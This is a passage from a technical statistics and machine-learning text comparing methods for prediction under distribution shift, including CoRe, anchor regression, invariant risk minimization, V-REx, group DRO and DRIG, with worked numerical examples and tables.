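This is a generalized ridge formula. Ordinary ridge regression has the identity matrix in place of W and so penalizes all coefficients alike, whereas CoRe penalizes each direction according to how much the predictors vary within objects. Here, E[XᵀX] has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1.25), E[XᵀY] is (1, 1), and the only non-zero entry of W is 0.25, for the style feature. The solution is

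core coefficient = (1 + λ)/(6 + 2λ)

style coefficient = 4/(6 + 2λ).

The expected squared error is (1 − core coefficient − style coefficient)² + (core coefficient)² + 0.25 (style coefficient)². If the style relation reverses, so that the style feature becomes −Y + S, the first term becomes (1 − core coefficient + style coefficient)².

| | λ = 0 (pooled) | λ = 4 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core coefficient | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
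| Style coefficient | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Error as in training (style = Y + S) | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Error if style carries no information (style = S) | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Error if the relation reverses (style = −Y + S) | 2.39 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

Ignoring the style feature gives complete protection but triples the error on familiar data, so it helps only if the relation between style and Y weakens considerably. Suppose the style feature becomes rY + S, where r is 1 in training. As r falls from 1, the predictor with λ = 4 overtakes the pooled predictor at about 0.48, and the one that ignores style overtakes it at about 0.35.

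A ridge penalty strong enough to raise the training error to the same 0.28 gives an error of 1.33 after the reversal, compared with 1.01 for CoRe. Under ridge, the style coefficient stays larger than the core coefficient, so the error after the reversal never falls below 1, the error from always predicting zero. Penalizing the variance given Y alone is no better, since the style coefficient stays at four times the core coefficient however strong the penalty is.

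The formula also has an exact worst-case interpretation, similar to the measurement-error argument for ridge regression. Adding independent noise with covariance λW to the predictors raises the expected squared error by λbᵀWb, which is the CoRe penalty. With λ = 4, the method minimizes the error on future data where S has five times its training variance. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe CoRe as robust under "noise scaling". A reversal instead changes how style depends on the outcome. The general theorems on CoRe allow such changes.

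### Arbitrarily strong style shifts

The first theorem of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier, with two possible outcomes. It makes the following assumptions:

- Style affects the image linearly: image = g(core) + W·style. The matrix W, which is different from the W in the illustration, gives the effect of each style feature on each pixel, and g can be any smooth function.
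- The columns of W are linearly independent, so each of the q style features has its own effect on the image.
- Given the outcome and the object, style has a positive density around zero, which means that it varies in every direction.
- With a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, the data contain at least q grouped examples, counting every member of a group except the first.

The worst case now covers arbitrarily large shifts in style, and the loss is logistic, so it grows without limit as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. By the theorem, the pooled estimator's worst-case loss is infinite with probability 1. As the sample grows, the worst-case loss of CoRe with unlimited λ approaches the lowest that any classifier of this form can achieve.

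The proof depends on whether the score of a classifier with weights θ changes with style. If Wᵀθ is not zero, it does, and a large enough style shift in a direction that changes the score makes the classifier confidently wrong about one of the outcomes. Even a weak dependence on style is enough, because the shifts have no upper limit. Ordinary pooled training would avoid this dependence only if the slope of the training loss were exactly zero in every style direction at the best style-free solution, which has probability zero because style varies continuously.

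When λ is infinite, CoRe must give every member of a group the same score. Two images of the same object differ by W times the difference in their style, so θ must be orthogonal to the difference between the images. If the groups contain q linearly independent style differences, θ is orthogonal to every column of W and style no longer affects the score. CoRe picks the classifier with the smallest training loss among those that satisfy this constraint, and this classifier approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows.

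A classifier with infinite loss can still get some answers right. If a shift pushes all scores the same way, the classifier is right about one outcome and wrong about the other, so its error rate is 50 percent when the two outcomes are equally common. A shift that depends on the outcome can raise the error rate above 50 percent.

With fewer than q grouped examples, at least one style direction is left unconstrained, and in practice a number near q can still be too few. In an experiment with drawings of stick figures, results varied widely between training runs with 20 grouped examples but were similar with 50, 500 and 2,000. Groups also give no protection against a feature that never varies within them. If each patient's scans all come from one machine, for instance, the groups contain no information about how changing machines affects an image.

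A few groups can protect all images because the effect of style is linear. If brightness adds the same pattern of pixel values to every picture, one pair of photographs reveals that pattern for all of them. If its effect depends on the object, a pair showing one face may reveal little about the effect on another. The theorem does not cover that case, although the method can still work. In a simulation by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, the core feature was a point's distance from the origin and the style feature was its angle, so a good classifier needed a circular boundary. They trained a small neural network on 20,000 points with 500 grouped examples. After the angles changed, the pooled network misclassified about 58 percent of test points, while CoRe with λ = 1 misclassified almost none. Networks trained with weaker penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 did equally well on the training data but did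 not learn the circular boundary.

### Small style shifts

The second theorem applies to general loss functions and predictors and to a finite λ. In it, the size of a style shift, ξ (xi), is measured relative to the variation already present within groups. With one style feature, ξ is the average squared shift divided by the within-group variance, so a shift of two within-group standard deviations has ξ = 4. With several style features, ξ also accounts for their correlations, so a given change gives a smaller ξ in a direction where style already varies a lot.

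For shifts of size up to ξ, the theorem states that

worst-case loss ≈ ordinary loss + √ξ × (average within-group standard deviation of the loss).

The right-hand side is the CoRe objective with λ = √ξ, in the variant that penalizes the standard deviation of the loss. Shifts twice as large have four times the ξ, so an analyst preparing for them would double λ.

A small shift in style changes the loss by roughly the slope of the loss times the shift. The worst shift points along the slope and raises the loss by √ξ times the slope's steepness, with style measured in within-group standard deviations. Small variations in style among photographs of one person change the loss along the same slope, so the losses within a group spread out more when the slope is steeper. An analyst can therefore estimate the possible damage from that spread without knowing what the style features are.

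The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly under shifts, with bounded second derivatives, and that the within-group variance of style is at most a small number ζ. It is about the true training distribution, so applying it to a sample also requires that the average loss and the penalty converge to their true values for all candidate predictors at once.

The formula identifies the leading term but does not give a numerical bound. The stated approximation error is of the order of ξ or ζ, whichever is larger, and the penalty term can be no larger than that order. The definition of the shifts also limits only the average shift over all groups, but the proof finds the worst shift of size ξ in each group separately. If only the average is limited, a shift can concentrate on the groups where it does most harm. The appropriate penalty is then the square root of the average within-group variance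 of the loss, which is at least as large as the average standard deviation.

The linear illustration shows how quickly the approximation deteriorates. For a linear predictor and squared error, the worst case over shifts with average size ξ has an exact formula:

√(worst-case error) = √(training error) + √ξ × (within-group standard deviation of the predictions).

For the pooled predictor, the last factor is 0.33. At ξ = 0.25, the worst-case error is 0.33, and the approximation that keeps only terms up to √ξ gives 0.30. The reversal from Y + S to −Y + S subtracts 2Y from the style feature, so its size is 4/0.25 = 16. At that size, the worst-case error is 3.03, compared with 2.39 from the reversal itself, but the approximation gives only 1.26 because it leaves out a term proportional to ξ, which dominates when shifts are large. In this example, the best linear predictor ignores style once ξ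 reaches 2.

### Choosing λ

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen acknowledge that the choice of λ is somewhat subjective, because it depends on how much protection the user wants. They suggest using the largest λ before the validation loss begins to increase considerably. In the linear illustration, someone willing to accept an error of 0.28 instead of 0.17 would choose λ = 4.

This rule limits the loss of accuracy on familiar data but does not estimate the size of future shifts. As with γ, minimizing the validation loss would often give too weak a penalty. The exception is when the training sample is small, because chance associations between style and outcome may not recur even in new data from the same source. The relation λ = √ξ gives some guidance on proportions, but it applies to the true within-group standard deviation, not to an average over groups that mostly contain a single image.

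The penalty can also be used as a diagnostic. An analyst trains one model with the penalty and one without it (the pooled model), then computes Ĉ for both on held-out groups. A much larger value for the pooled model suggests that it relies on style. In one of the face data sets, the values were 18.9 for the pooled network and 0.7 for CoRe. If both values are small, style probably has little predictive power in the data, so the penalty has little to correct.

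### The link to adversarial logit pairing

A similar penalty appeared in research on defending classifiers against adversarial examples. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, paired each training image with an altered copy and penalized the squared difference between their logits. For a group of two, the variance in Ĉ is

(f(x₁) − f(x₂))²/4,

so the two penalties are the same apart from a constant that λ can absorb. CoRe also accepts larger groups and naturally occurring pairs.

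Kannan and colleagues also tried pairing images at random, usually from different classes, and were surprised that this made digit classifiers more resistant to attack. The expected squared difference between the predictions for two random images is twice the total variance of the predictions, so random pairing discourages variation between groups as well as within them. They suspected that it worked by making the logits smaller and the classifier less confident. On one data set, penalizing the size of the logits directly worked even better.

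Kannan and colleagues' main result, 27.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against attackers with full knowledge of the model, did not hold up. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the attack for more steps and reduced the released model's accuracy to 0.6 percent. Kannan and colleagues accepted this finding but said their figures came from other, unreleased models.

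The CoRe theorems gave no reason to expect success here. An attacker can change every pixel independently, so there are as many style directions as pixels, and a training pair shows only the one alteration that a particular attack found. A change in lighting or image quality usually involves far fewer directions, and later work has continued to use pairs for such changes. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses a few pairs that differ only in an irrelevant attribute, such as the background behind a bird, to correct the direction of training steps.

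### CoRe and anchor regression side by side

| | Anchor regression | CoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | A variable that marks or drives differences, such as a hospital label | IDs that link some examples of the same object |
| What the penalty reduces | The part of the prediction error that the anchor predicts | Differences between predictions (or losses) within an ID group |
| Model of the data | Linear equations, possibly with hidden confounders | The outcome produces the image through core and style features |
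| Shifts covered | Those in directions in which the anchor moved the training data, including shifts in the outcome or hidden variables | Those in style features that vary within groups |
| Guarantee | Exact for every γ | In the limit for strong shifts if style acts linearly; to first order for small shifts |

The choice between anchor regression and CoRe depends largely on what information the data contain. Patient records from ten hospitals suit anchor regression but are no use for CoRe if each patient appears only once. Photographs that include several pictures of some people suit CoRe, even if their source is unknown. CoRe also works with neural networks, whereas the exact anchor guarantee is limited to linear prediction. However, anchor regression can cover shifts in hidden causes of the outcome, which the CoRe model does not include.

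Both methods treat variation in the training data as a sample of what may change, but anchor regression penalizes differences between environments, while CoRe penalizes differences within objects. Confusing the two kinds of label can therefore greatly increase error under shift. If an analyst used object identity as the anchor in the linear illustration, anchor regression with large γ would push the average error for every object toward zero by giving the core feature a coefficient of 0 and the style feature a coefficient of 1. The training error would be reasonably low at 0.25, but it would rise to 4.25 if the style relation reversed, well above the pooled estimator's 2.39.

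## How the two penalties differ from invariance-based methods in theory

Anchor regression and CoRe reduce certain differences but eliminate them only if the penalty is infinite. An *invariance-based method* looks for a predictor for which some stated property is exactly the same in every training environment, on the reasoning that a relationship common to all observed hospitals will probably hold in the next one. Many of these methods also use a penalty in practice, but only to approximate the exact condition. Invariance-based methods differ in which property they hold equal, and can return very different predictors on the same data.

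### What each method holds equal

In invariant causal prediction, Peters and colleagues accept a subset of predictors only if one set of coefficients gives residuals that have the same distribution in every environment and are independent of those predictors. A hidden confounder usually breaks this independence.

The method needs predictors that could plausibly be causes, so it does not suit raw pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) instead applies the idea to features that a network learns. In the paper's example, 80 percent of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90 percent in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both sets, but its strength differs, which suggests that a classifier should ignore it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a predictor into a representation, which turns the input into features,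 and a final layer, which turns the features into a prediction. The same final layer must be the best possible in every environment. Among the predictors that meet this condition, IRM picks the one with the smallest total error.

This nested problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues also propose a practical version, IRMv1. It reduces the final layer to a single number that multiplies every prediction, and fixes that number at 1. The penalty is the squared slope of each environment's error with respect to the number. If raising all predictions by a few percent would lower the error in one hospital, the slope there is not zero and the predictor incurs a penalty. For squared error and a predictor f, the penalty is zero when

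E[f(X)(Y − f(X))] = 0 in every environment.

V-REx aims to equalize risk across environments, where the risk in an environment is the expected loss there. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) assumes that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but more strongly. If a predictor has risks of 4 and 6 in two environments, giving them weights of −1 and 2 extrapolates to a risk of 8. If the two risks were equal, the extrapolated risk would equal them too. V-REx is a simpler variant of this approach that minimizes the sum of the risks plus β times their variance.

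Group distributionally robust optimization minimizes the largest environment risk and does not require the risks to be equal. It protects against any mixture of the training environments, because a mixture cannot have a higher risk than its worst component. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that the method achieves little in a large network that fits the training data perfectly, because even the largest training loss is then close to zero. The same problem affects V-REx and the anchor penalty, since both depend on training errors.

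Counterfactual invariance is a condition on individual predictions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls a predictor f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would be if an irrelevant attribute had the value z. For instance, a classifier of film reviews should give the same score if only the reviewer's name changes. Usually only one version of each input exists, so the method penalizes violations of the condition's consequences that can be measured in ordinary data. Those consequences depend on which variables cause which, so a penalty that suits one causal structure may perform badly in another.

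CoRe is closest to this last condition. The photographs in an ID group are approximately versions of the same input, so CoRe can directly penalize differences between its predictions for them. With infinite λ, linear style effects and enough groups, it produces a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to style. The other methods need environment labels, and if all the data come from one environment, they reduce to ordinary training.

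### Splitting risk into mean and variance

Let μ_e be the mean residual in environment e, and σ_e² the variance of the residuals there. For squared error,

risk in e = μ_e² + σ_e².

Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, uses this split to compare the methods. If w_e is the share of the data from environment e, anchor regression minimizes

Σ w_e σ_e² + γ Σ w_e μ_e².

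Raising γ therefore increases only the weight of the mean residuals. V-REx and group optimization use the total risk, so they depend on both parts.

Suppose a predictor has a mean residual of 2 and a residual variance of 5 in one hospital, and a mean residual of 0 and a variance of 9 in another. Both risks are 9, so the V-REx penalty, which measures differences in risk, is zero. If the first hospital's shift doubled, its mean residual would rise to 4 and its risk to 21. Anchor regression penalizes this predictor because its mean residual in the first hospital is not zero.

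The opposite error is also possible when one environment is noisier than the rest for reasons no predictor can change. V-REx and group optimization may then give up accuracy in the other environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish noise from poor fit. Londschien's method keeps the anchor split but gives more weight to the environments with the largest mean residuals.

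### The methods on the gene example

In the gene example, X has a causal coefficient of 1, and a hidden gene H affects both X and Y. Suppose we predict Y with bX and no intercept, and let d = b − 1 as before. In an environment that shifts X by a, the residual has mean −da and variance 2d² − 4d + 5. The slope with the smallest mean squared error in that environment is b = 1 + 2/(a² + 2).

The original batches have shifts of +1 and −1. The mean residuals are −d and d, so their squares are equal and both environments have the same risk for every b. The V-REx penalty is therefore always zero, and V-REx returns OLS however large β is. Group optimization also returns OLS. The best slope is 5/3 in both environments, so OLS also satisfies the IRMv1 condition. Anchor regression still moves towards the causal slope, because the squared mean residuals are equal but not zero.

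The OLS slope satisfies only the simplified form of IRM. The expected outcome given X = x is 2x − 1 in the batch with shift +1 and 2x + 1 in the other. An unrestricted final layer would fit a different relationship in each batch, so the predictor fails IRM's full condition.

If the shifts are instead 0 and 2, the risks differ by 4d². This difference is zero only at the causal slope, so V-REx approaches that slope as β grows. The approach is slow because the penalty is proportional to d⁴, which is almost flat near the causal slope. The V-REx slope is 1.42 at β = 1 and still 1.15 at β = 100.

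IRM fails on the same data. The best slopes in the two environments are 2 and 1.33, so no non-zero slope is best in both. The causal slope is best in neither, because H contributes to both X and the residual Y − X, so their product averages 2 instead of 0. The only linear predictor that meets IRM's condition is b = 0, which predicts zero for every case and has risks of 11 and 15. Invariant causal prediction finds no acceptable subset in either version of the example, so it returns no causes.

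The table gives the slope each method selects. In the last column, the environment with shift 0 also has extra noise of variance 4 in the outcome.

| | Shifts −1 and +1 | Shifts 0 and 2 | Shifts 0 and 2, extra noise at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| V-REx (β → ∞) | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Group optimization | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| IRM (single-number final layer) | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

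The extra noise does not affect OLS or anchor regression, because it adds the same amount to their objectives for every b, but it moves V-REx away from the causal slope. OLS has risks of 7.5 and 4.5 in the two environments, and a slope of 2 makes both risks 7. V-REx therefore equalizes the risks mainly by predicting worse in the quieter environment. If a later environment had the original noise level and shifted X by 5, the expected squared error would be 28 for the slope of 2, 9.75 for OLS and 5.08 for anchor regression.

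Adding an intercept to the predictor changes these comparisons. Shifts of 0 and 2 give the same data as shifts of −1 and +1, except that X and Y are measured from a different zero. With an intercept, V-REx can return the OLS solution, (5/3)X − 2/3. Its mean residuals are 2/3 and −2/3, so the risks are again equal and the penalty is zero. Anchor regression gives a slope of 1.29 at γ = 5, as in the first column. IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty returns 1.71X − 1, whose slope is further from the causal value than the OLS slope. If the data are centred first, IRMv1 returns the OLS solution.

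A third environment resolves the ambiguity for V-REx. With an intercept c, the squared mean residual is (da + c)², which cannot take the same value for three different shifts unless d is zero. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses a similar argument to prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients in a linear system, given three distinct interventions on each predictor. The theorem assumes that the data include all causes of the outcome and that the noise level is constant.

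### When environments differ only in variance

Anchor regression also misses some differences between environments. Suppose that neither environment shifts the mean of X in the gene example, but the second adds noise with variance 4 to X. The risks are the same as for shifts of 0 and 2, so V-REx without an intercept again approaches the causal slope. But all mean residuals are zero, so the anchor penalty has no effect and anchor regression gives the OLS solution.

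The example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to motivate IRM is also of this kind:

X₁ = noise of variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

One environment has σ² = 10 and the other σ² = 20. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect, so a recalibration of the instrument that records X₂ could make it misleading. The methods give these coefficients for linear predictors:

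| | X₁ (cause) | X₂ (effect) |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, and anchor regression at any γ | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Group optimization | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| V-REx (β → ∞) | 0 | 1 |
| IRM | 1 | 0 |

In this example, IRM identifies the cause, X₁, from two environments. V-REx relies entirely on the effect, X₂, because predicting from X₂ gives an error variance of 1 in both environments, while predicting from X₁ gives 10 in one and 20 in the other. If a recalibration added 10 to X₂, the expected squared error of the V-REx predictor would rise from 1 to 101. Invariant causal prediction accepts no subset of predictors, since even the correct one has residuals whose variance differs between environments.

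The contrast with the gene example comes from the type of disturbance. IRM tolerates a changing noise level in the outcome but not a hidden confounder of X and Y. V-REx can tolerate the confounder if the shifts are informative, but not the changing noise level.

### Theoretical criticisms of IRM

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses classification with unlimited data from each environment. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the averages of the environmental features vary. If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best predictor based on the invariant features alone only when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the IRM condition and has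 a lower training risk, so IRM selects it.

For example, suppose two environmental features have averages of 1 and 3 for the positive class in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another, with the opposite signs for the negative class and equal noise throughout. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for the positive class in both environments. IRM treats the sum as invariant, although its relationship to the class would reverse in a third environment with averages of −1 and −3. Photographs may have thousands of such features, more than the number of environments in most data sets.

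The anchor regression theorem holds even with few environments, because it covers only shifts in directions that the anchor has already produced.

For nonlinear inputs, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant predictor near the training environments and like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is almost zero because hardly any training examples fall outside the region where it behaves like the invariant predictor. With 1,000 environmental features, the fraction outside can be below one in ten trillion. In an environment far enough from the training data, it matches the ordinarily trained predictor on almost every example, and if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97 percent of the time. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a real network would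 find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend both results to V-REx and similar methods.

The gap between full IRM and its single-number version is the main concern of Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. They reduce a test with coloured digits to two binary clues. The digit's shape agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in every environment. Its colour agrees 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 75 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test environment. The expected losses, in half the squared error, are:

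| | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Single-number IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores colour and does slightly worse on the training data. Single-number IRM relies on colour even more than ordinary training does, and this reliance grows as the penalty gets stronger. The condition on a single multiplier is much weaker than the one on an unrestricted final layer, and it admits extra solutions that are not invariant in the intended sense. Adding training environments does not help if colour agrees with the label more than 72 percent of the time in each.

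Kamath and colleagues also find problems with the exact condition. For instance, an invariant predictor can have different risks in different environments. They construct a case in which one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and another has a slightly lower loss in the training environments but a higher loss in others. IRM returns the second because it has the lowest training loss of the invariant predictors.

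Sampling error can also make single-number IRM fail. In one example with three environments, the method recovers the correct predictor from the true distributions. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities by at most 0.005, as random sampling might, only the predictor that always outputs zero still satisfied the condition exactly. A finite penalty can avoid this, but they knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

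They also prove a more favourable result for the full condition when the inputs and outcomes have finitely many values. If the environments belong to a family that varies analytically (a strong form of smoothness) with some underlying parameter, almost any two training environments determine which representations are invariant across the whole family.

### Replies and later work

Some researchers responded by changing which quantity must be equal across environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reverses IRM's condition. IRM requires the average outcome for a given prediction to be equal, whereas the new method, MRI, requires the average prediction for a given outcome to be equal. On a small regression problem with a misleading feature, ordinary training had a test risk of 1.37 and an ideal predictor had 0.46. Depending on the optimization procedure, IRMv1 had 1.00 or 0.62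 and MRI had 0.54 or 0.46. Part of IRMv1's poor performance therefore came from the optimization procedure.

A different change deals with hidden confounders. IRM fails in the gene example because it requires the average of X times the residual to be zero, while at the causal slope this average is 2 in both environments. Causal Dantzig (Rothenhäusler et al., 2019) requires only that the average be the same in every environment. With shifts of 0 and 2, the averages are 4 − 2b and 8 − 6b, which are equal only at the causal slope, b = 1. With shifts of −1 and +1, they are equal for every b, so this condition does not identify the causal slope.

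*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) builds a related condition into a method that combines accuracy in two environments with a penalty based on the difference between their risks. Under this condition, the causal coefficients are a stationary point of the risk difference, where its slope is zero. In the gene example, the difference of 4d² has such a point at d = 0. Unlike anchor regression, the general form of the method does not require a linear model.

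*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proves a robustness guarantee for an invariance penalty of finite strength. IRM had no such guarantee. The paper also shows that an infinite penalty may not recover the causal function, because a predictor that exploits confounding can satisfy the observable invariance condition and have a smaller risk. In one such case, ordinary least squares has a penalty of zero, so the method returns it at every strength, just as V-REx does in the gene example with shifts of −1 and +1.

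According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), a set of predictors that contains all the direct causes of the outcome and nothing the outcome influences is exactly invariant, even if it also contains variables that are not causes. The direct causes are therefore at best the smallest invariant set, and identifying them requires two separate conditions on the environments. This matters more for explanation than for prediction, because the extra variables do not make the predictor unstable.

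Searching for an invariant set also takes a lot of computation. Thirty predictors have more than a billion subsets, and each extra predictor doubles the number. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) examines this barrier and notes that methods similar to instrumental variables avoid it only by making stronger assumptions. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes several alternatives to an exhaustive search, including EILLS, which adds an invariance penalty to regression while selecting variables, and NegDRO, which uses the invariance of risks to estimate causal coefficients.

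### Exact invariance or a bounded penalty

The argument for exact invariance is strongest when nobody knows how large future shifts will be. If its assumptions hold, an invariant predictor has the same error under a shift of 10 as under a shift of 1. A bounded penalty does not protect against shifts beyond its limit. In the gene example, anchor regression with γ = 5 has an expected squared error of 12.2 when the shift is 10, compared with 5 for the causal slope. Invariance can also support a scientific explanation, which a compromise between prediction and stability usually cannot.

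The argument for a bounded penalty is that exact invariance discards information that would help under ordinary conditions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call exact guarantees "too conservative" for this reason. For linear models with shifts in X, Kostin and colleagues show that the best coefficients for bounded shifts are the causal coefficients plus a correction that uses the confounding. In the gene example, this correction is 2/(2 + γ), the amount by which the anchor coefficient exceeds the causal one. An exactly invariant predictor omits it even when the shifts are small enough for the correction to help.

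A bounded penalty is also less sensitive to imperfect conditions. Bühlmann notes that invariance may hold only approximately, and that a test with enough data will then reject every candidate, including the useful ones. Anchor regression has no pass-or-fail test, so a small violation usually changes its coefficients only slightly. Kostin and colleagues add that the training environments are rarely varied enough to identify the invariant predictor.

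A bounded penalty still requires a guess about the size of future shifts. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proposes a compromise that assumes little uncertainty about relationships that appear invariant and more about those that vary between environments. This loses less accuracy than guarding equally against changes in both.

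## Shifts the guarantees do not cover

An analyst has to guess the direction of future shifts as well as their size, because the anchor theorem covers a shift only if the anchor moved the training data in the same direction. The theorem also covers only differences in averages. It measures the training shifts by their average square, so a rare large shift counts for little. It assumes a linear predictor and squared error, which do not suit every outcome. Researchers have extended the method to address each of these limits, but every extension needs a further assumption or gives up some accuracy.

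### Directions that never varied in training

Suppose the training hospitals differ in the age of their patients but all use the same blood analyser. A new analyser would shift the data in a direction in which the anchor never moved them. Kostin and colleagues study how well any predictor can do against such shifts. In their model, an environment adds a shift to the predictors and does not act directly on the outcome or the hidden variables:

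X = shift + η

Y = Xβ + ξ

Here β contains the causal coefficients, and η and ξ are noise terms that are correlated if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y. Let Σ_η be the covariance matrix of η, and Σ_ηξ the covariance of η with ξ. If the average of vvᵀ for future shifts v stays within a matrix M, the best coefficients are

b = β + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹ Σ_ηξ.

The last term is the correction for confounding mentioned earlier, which equals 2/(2 + γ) in the gene example. It shrinks as M grows.

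When M contains only directions that varied in training, the training data determine b even if they don't determine β. When M contains a new direction, the data no longer determine b, because a predictor that strongly affects the outcome can produce the same training data as one that has no effect but shares a hidden cause with the outcome. The two cases differ only once something shifts the predictor. The training data therefore determine only a range of possible values for the worst-case risk, a situation statisticians call partial identification.

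Kostin and colleagues respond by taking the worst case twice. For a given b, they consider every system that fits the training data and find the worst-case risk of b in each. The largest of these values is the *worst-case robust risk*. It would be infinite if the unknown effects could be arbitrarily large, so they assume that the length of β is at most some constant C. Let C₀ be the greatest length that this leaves for the undetermined part of β, b_new the part of b that lies in the new directions, and γ′ the limit on the squared size of new shifts. The worst-case robust risk is then

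(worst-case risk over familiar shifts) + γ′ (C₀ + |b_new|)².

In the worst compatible system, the new shift pushes the outcome one way and the prediction the other, so the two lengths add up.

Suppose the gene example has a second predictor, X₂ = H + noise, alongside the original, X₁. The noise again has variance 1. X₂ has no effect on Y, and the batches never shift it. Outside knowledge limits its effect only to between −1 and 1, so C₀ is 1. The last column of the table gives the predictor with the smallest worst-case robust risk for γ = 5 and shifts of up to 2 in X₂ (γ′ = 4).

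| | OLS | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Smallest worst-case robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of X₁ | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Coefficient of X₂ | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Squared error, shifts as in training | 2.60 | 2.75 | 4.10 |
| Error if X₂ also shifts by 2 | 5.16 | 6.16 | 4.10 |
| The same, if the effect of X₂ were −1 | 15.56 | 17.54 | 8.10 |

Anchor regression relies on X₂, a sign of the hidden gene, more than OLS does. The batches never disturbed X₂, so the penalty moves weight onto it from X₁. Protecting a predictor against familiar shifts can therefore make it more vulnerable to new ones.

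The best predictor in the last column gives X₂ a coefficient of zero. Kostin and colleagues prove that this is optimal in general once the new shifts are large enough. For smaller shifts, the best predictor keeps part of the coefficient (0.25 at γ′ = 1 in this example). OLS and anchor regression are suboptimal because nothing in their objectives reduces b_new, which is zero only if no confounding affects the new directions. As γ′ increases, their worst-case robust risk rises at a rate of (C₀ + |b_new|)², compared with C₀² for the best predictor. In the example, the rates are 3.24 for OLS, 3.70 for anchor regression and 1 for the best predictor. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit as the new shifts vanish.

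Even the best predictor's risk grows without limit as γ′ increases, whereas the smallest worst-case risk under familiar shifts levels off. No method can prevent this growth, because the training data contain no information about the effect that causes it.

Protecting against the worst possible system greatly reduces accuracy when the new shift does not occur, or when the unknown system is favourable. If each unit of X₂ raised Y by one unit, the error after the shift would be 2.76 for OLS, 2.78 for anchor regression and 8.10 for the predictor that ignores X₂. The analyst must also choose C and γ′ without help from the training outcomes. Records from the new hospital can help to set M even if their outcomes are still unknown, since M concerns only the predictors. The model also excludes shifts in the outcome and in hidden variables, which the original anchor theorem allows. Kostin and colleagues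 suggest that finding the system in which a given predictor would do worst could also help researchers decide which intervention to try in their next experiment.

### Changes in variance

Environments can also differ in spread. In the earlier variant of the gene example where the second environment only adds noise of variance 4 to X, anchor regression gives the OLS slope of 1.5 at every γ.

*Causality-oriented robustness* proposes DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), a method that uses such differences. It uses second moments, the averages of squares and products, which reflect both means and variances. DRIG requires a *reference environment* whose second moments are no larger in any direction than those of any other environment. In an experiment that includes cells with altered genes, the undisturbed cells might serve as the reference. An analyst can check the condition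 on the recorded X and Y.

Let R_e be the expected squared error in environment e, R_0 the error in the reference environment, and w_e the weight of environment e. DRIG minimizes

R_0 + γ Σ w_e (R_e − R_0).

DRIG is OLS on the reference environment at γ = 0 and OLS on all the data at γ = 1. It is the same as anchor regression if the environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift. With two environments, it becomes causal Dantzig as γ goes to infinity, which makes the average product of predictor and residual equal across environments.

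The guarantee follows from the same argument as the anchor theorem. Let S_e be the matrix of second moments of everything that enters the structural equations from outside in environment e, noise and shift together. The residual is a weighted sum of these inputs, so R_e = wᵀS_e w for some weights w that depend on b. The DRIG objective is therefore the largest expected squared error over all future inputs v that satisfy

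E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ Σ w_e (S_e − S_0).

Unlike the shifts in the anchor theorem, v replaces both the noise and the shift. The guarantee therefore covers changes in the noise variance, including interventions that multiply the noise instead of adding to it. It also covers interventions on the outcome and on hidden variables.

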